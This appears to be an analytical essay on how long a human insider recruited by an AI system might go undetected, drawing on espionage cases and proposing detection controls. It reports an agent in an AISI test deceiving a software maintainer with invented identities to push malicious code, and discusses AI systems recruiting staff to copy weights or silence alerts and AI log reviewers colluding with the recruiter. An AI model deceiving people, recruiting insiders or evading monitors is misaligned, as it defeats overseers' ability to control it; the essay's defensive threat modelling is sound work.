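The closest real event to an AI system recruiting an insider happened in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had given it internet access and switched off some safety filters. It is unclear how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

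The behaviour began on 25 July at the earliest, and AISI's network monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July, so it went unnoticed for about three days at most. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The first sign was an automatic alert, which is rare in the human cases. But the alert was about the agent's traffic, and it would not have exposed a person who had quietly agreed to help.

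### David Slater: recruited through a dating site

David Slater's case is the closest human parallel, because he gave secrets to somebody he knew through online messages. Slater, a retired army officer, worked as a civilian at US Strategic Command in Nebraska and attended classified briefings on Russia's war in Ukraine. According to the Justice Department, a contact on a foreign dating site who claimed to be a woman in Ukraine regularly asked him for secret information and called him her "secret informant love". He passed on details of military targets and Russian capabilities between about February and April 2022.

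The contact was almost certainly a person, since ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. But in a later Justice Department announcement, the U.S. attorney could describe the contact only as an "unknown online personality". An AI system could plausibly play that role now.

Slater's job ended in April 2022, and the authorities arrested him on 2 March 2024, about two years after he began. He pleaded guilty in July 2025 and was sentenced to 70 months that October. Brading, in *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*, credits a joint investigation by the Air Force and the FBI but does not explain what prompted it, so Slater could have gone undetected for any period up to about two years.

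He had learned the secrets in briefings, so a log of opened files would have recorded little. The messages showed what he disclosed and who had asked for it.

### Estimates for four kinds of task

The table applies the human cases to four things an AI might ask an employee to do. The entries in the last column are inferences that assume the employer reviews its logs about as well as the organisations in those cases did.

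| Task | Likeliest first trigger | Time undetected in human cases | Estimate for an AI's recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bulk copy | Alert on the transfer | Zhang, 2 days; Li (alleged), 17 days; Schulte, 321 days | Days if an alert works, otherwise a year or more |
| Repeated access outside one's duties | Review of access records, or a colleague | Thompson, at most 51 days; Teixeira, 14 to 15 months; Lemma, at least 16 months | 2 to 18 months |
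| Access within one's duties | Tip, or a stored conversation with the AI | Ding, 19 months; Montes, 9 to 13 years | One year to many |
| Help that touches no monitored system | Tip, or a stored conversation with the AI | Slater, up to about 2 years; Rocha, reportedly about 25 years | Probably years |

The bulk-copying estimate has a gap in the middle because the events that led to detection in the human cases, resignation for Zhang and Li and publication for Schulte, might not happen with an AI's recruit. The recruit might stay in the job, and an AI that wanted a copy of itself would have no obvious reason to publish it. Without a working alert, the employer might never discover the copying. But weights are well suited to an alert, because they are large files that few employees have any reason to move.

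When insiders open files outside their duties, the longer detection times come from organisations that did not examine their access records in time. A company that checked every week whether employees' file access matched their duties might detect such insiders within weeks. An AI may often ask a recruited employee for this kind of access. If it can already read most of a company's files, it would need a person mainly for those it cannot open, and these could easily fall outside the employee's normal work.

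For an insider who uses only the access his job gives him, Ding's case is a better guide than Montes's, because Ding worked for a company that builds AI. Detection could take longer than the 19 months it took in his case if the recruit gave a document to the company's own AI, since nothing would leave the network and the exchange would look like ordinary work.

A recent American case may add to the evidence that disclosures can continue for years. The complaint in *United States of America v. Courtney P. Williams* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, alleges that Williams passed on secret defence information between January 2022 and August 2025, or for three years and seven months. These dates are only alleged, and they do not establish when anyone first suspected her.

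The last row has the weakest support. An employee could tell an AI what a meeting had decided, or argue for loosening the AI's restrictions, and leave little or no trace in workplace logs. Slater and the former ambassador Victor Manuel Rocha are the best comparisons, but there is no firm date for when either was first suspected.

### Stored conversations as evidence

Investigators usually can't get a human handler's records, and for years they couldn't get the KGB's file on Hanssen. But if a company's own AI recruited an employee, the company might have the entire conversation on its servers from the first day.

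Questions to an AI have already served as evidence. The Justice Department alleged that Muneeb Akhter, a contractor who had just lost his job, deleted about 96 databases of US government information in February 2025. About a minute after deleting one, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system's logs. Longform.social reported that he later admitted the deletions in a statement of facts that includes his questions to the AI. A jury convicted his brother Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*.

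The agencies would have noticed 96 missing databases without the AI query. The query was useful because it showed what he intended more clearly than a log of deletions can. Prosecutors lost seven counts against Ding because they lacked proof of intent, and a record of an employee discussing a theft with an AI could provide that kind of proof.

But stored conversations, like the log of Hanssen's searches, can shorten the undetected period only if somebody reads them before suspecting anyone. Software could do the first reading, but when Levy and colleagues tested AI models as judges of other models' arguments on factual questions, the judges were generally good at recognising manipulation only when they had the source documents, and could not do it without them. An open request to copy a secret file should be easier to recognise than a misleading summary, so a monitor might detect the engineer's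 case sooner than the analyst's.

The employer may have no record of the conversation between an employee and the AI system recruiting them. If the employee uses a public chatbot at home, only the chatbot's provider may have a record, and the provider may not know that the user has access to secrets. If an AI posed as a person on a dating site, that site would have the messages.

### Many approaches and no defectors

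An AI system can talk to thousands of people at once, which no case officer could do. This makes recruitment easier but also riskier for the recruiter. Suppose that 2% of the employees it approaches agree to help and 5% report the approach. It would then have to approach an average of 50 people to gain one recruit, and the chance that none of the 50 reports it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the employer made reporting easier and the share who report rose to 10%, that chance would fall to about 0.5%.

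One report could then expose other recruits, because investigators could search the stored conversations for similar approaches. Staff did something similar in the AISI incident, reviewing all 122 test runs after the first alert and finding unsanctioned actions in ten. The calculation assumes that people decide independently and recognise a recruitment attempt, which the analyst in the scenario did not. Relying on reports also offers little protection against an AI that cultivates only one person.

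If no foreign service is involved, there are no defectors or allies to expose the insider, as they exposed several of the longest-serving spies. In the earlier invented example, losing them would raise the average career from five years to 6.7, because only log reviews, at a rate of 0.15 a year, would remain. Log reviews would not expose a recruit like Montes either, so the average for such recruits would have no limit.

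Reviewing the AI's conversations could more than make up for the loss of defectors as a way to expose spies. If reviews caught each recruit at a rate of 0.5 per year, even a recruit who reads only what the job requires would go undetected for just two years on average. No published data establish the real rate, so this example shows only how much the time to detection depends on it. Investigators who found a conversation could also continue it themselves, as the FBI does in a sting.

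### AI as a reviewer of logs and a threat to them

AI could make log reviews much cheaper by checking each alert against the employee's duties, travel and recent work.

OpenAI reportedly uses a version of ChatGPT to investigate leaks by staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which cites The Information. When a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, security staff give the text to the model, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The model lists the files and channels that contain the published information, and who had access to them. Like other searches after publication, this can shorten only the attribution period. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

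Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing the theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models as a security goal. Levy and colleagues note that the security standard Anthropic adopted in 2025 is meant to withstand "basic insiders" but not highly sophisticated ones. A senior security engineer like the one in their scenario would presumably count as highly sophisticated.

Giving AI this work is dangerous because the same system could be both the reviewer and the recruiter. Joshua Schulte deleted logs that he had the power to administer, and Nathan Laatsch worked in the division that monitored his colleagues. Lawfare compares AI systems with Hanssen and Ames, who understood the checks on them well enough to shape what the checkers saw. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents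 at AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small deployment of their own without humans knowing.

Whether AI review helps on balance depends on how likely the AI reviewer is to also be the recruiter. Suppose an AI's recruit would go unnoticed for 24 months under human review, 6 months under a trustworthy AI reviewer, and 60 months if the reviewer were also the recruiter. AI review would shorten the average as long as the chance that the reviewer was the recruiter stayed below one in three, since 6 × 2/3 + 60 × 1/3 = 24. But the average understates the danger, because a system that controlled the reviews could also recruit more people.

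An employer can keep most of the benefit by limiting what the reviewing system can change. The employer could store logs where no AI agent can edit them and have another developer's model check a sample of the reviews. Levy and colleagues recommend that several people approve any transfer of weights or change to the sandboxes that confine AI agents. If that rule had also covered silencing alerts, the analyst in their scenario would have had a colleague with time to check what the AI was asking her to switch off.
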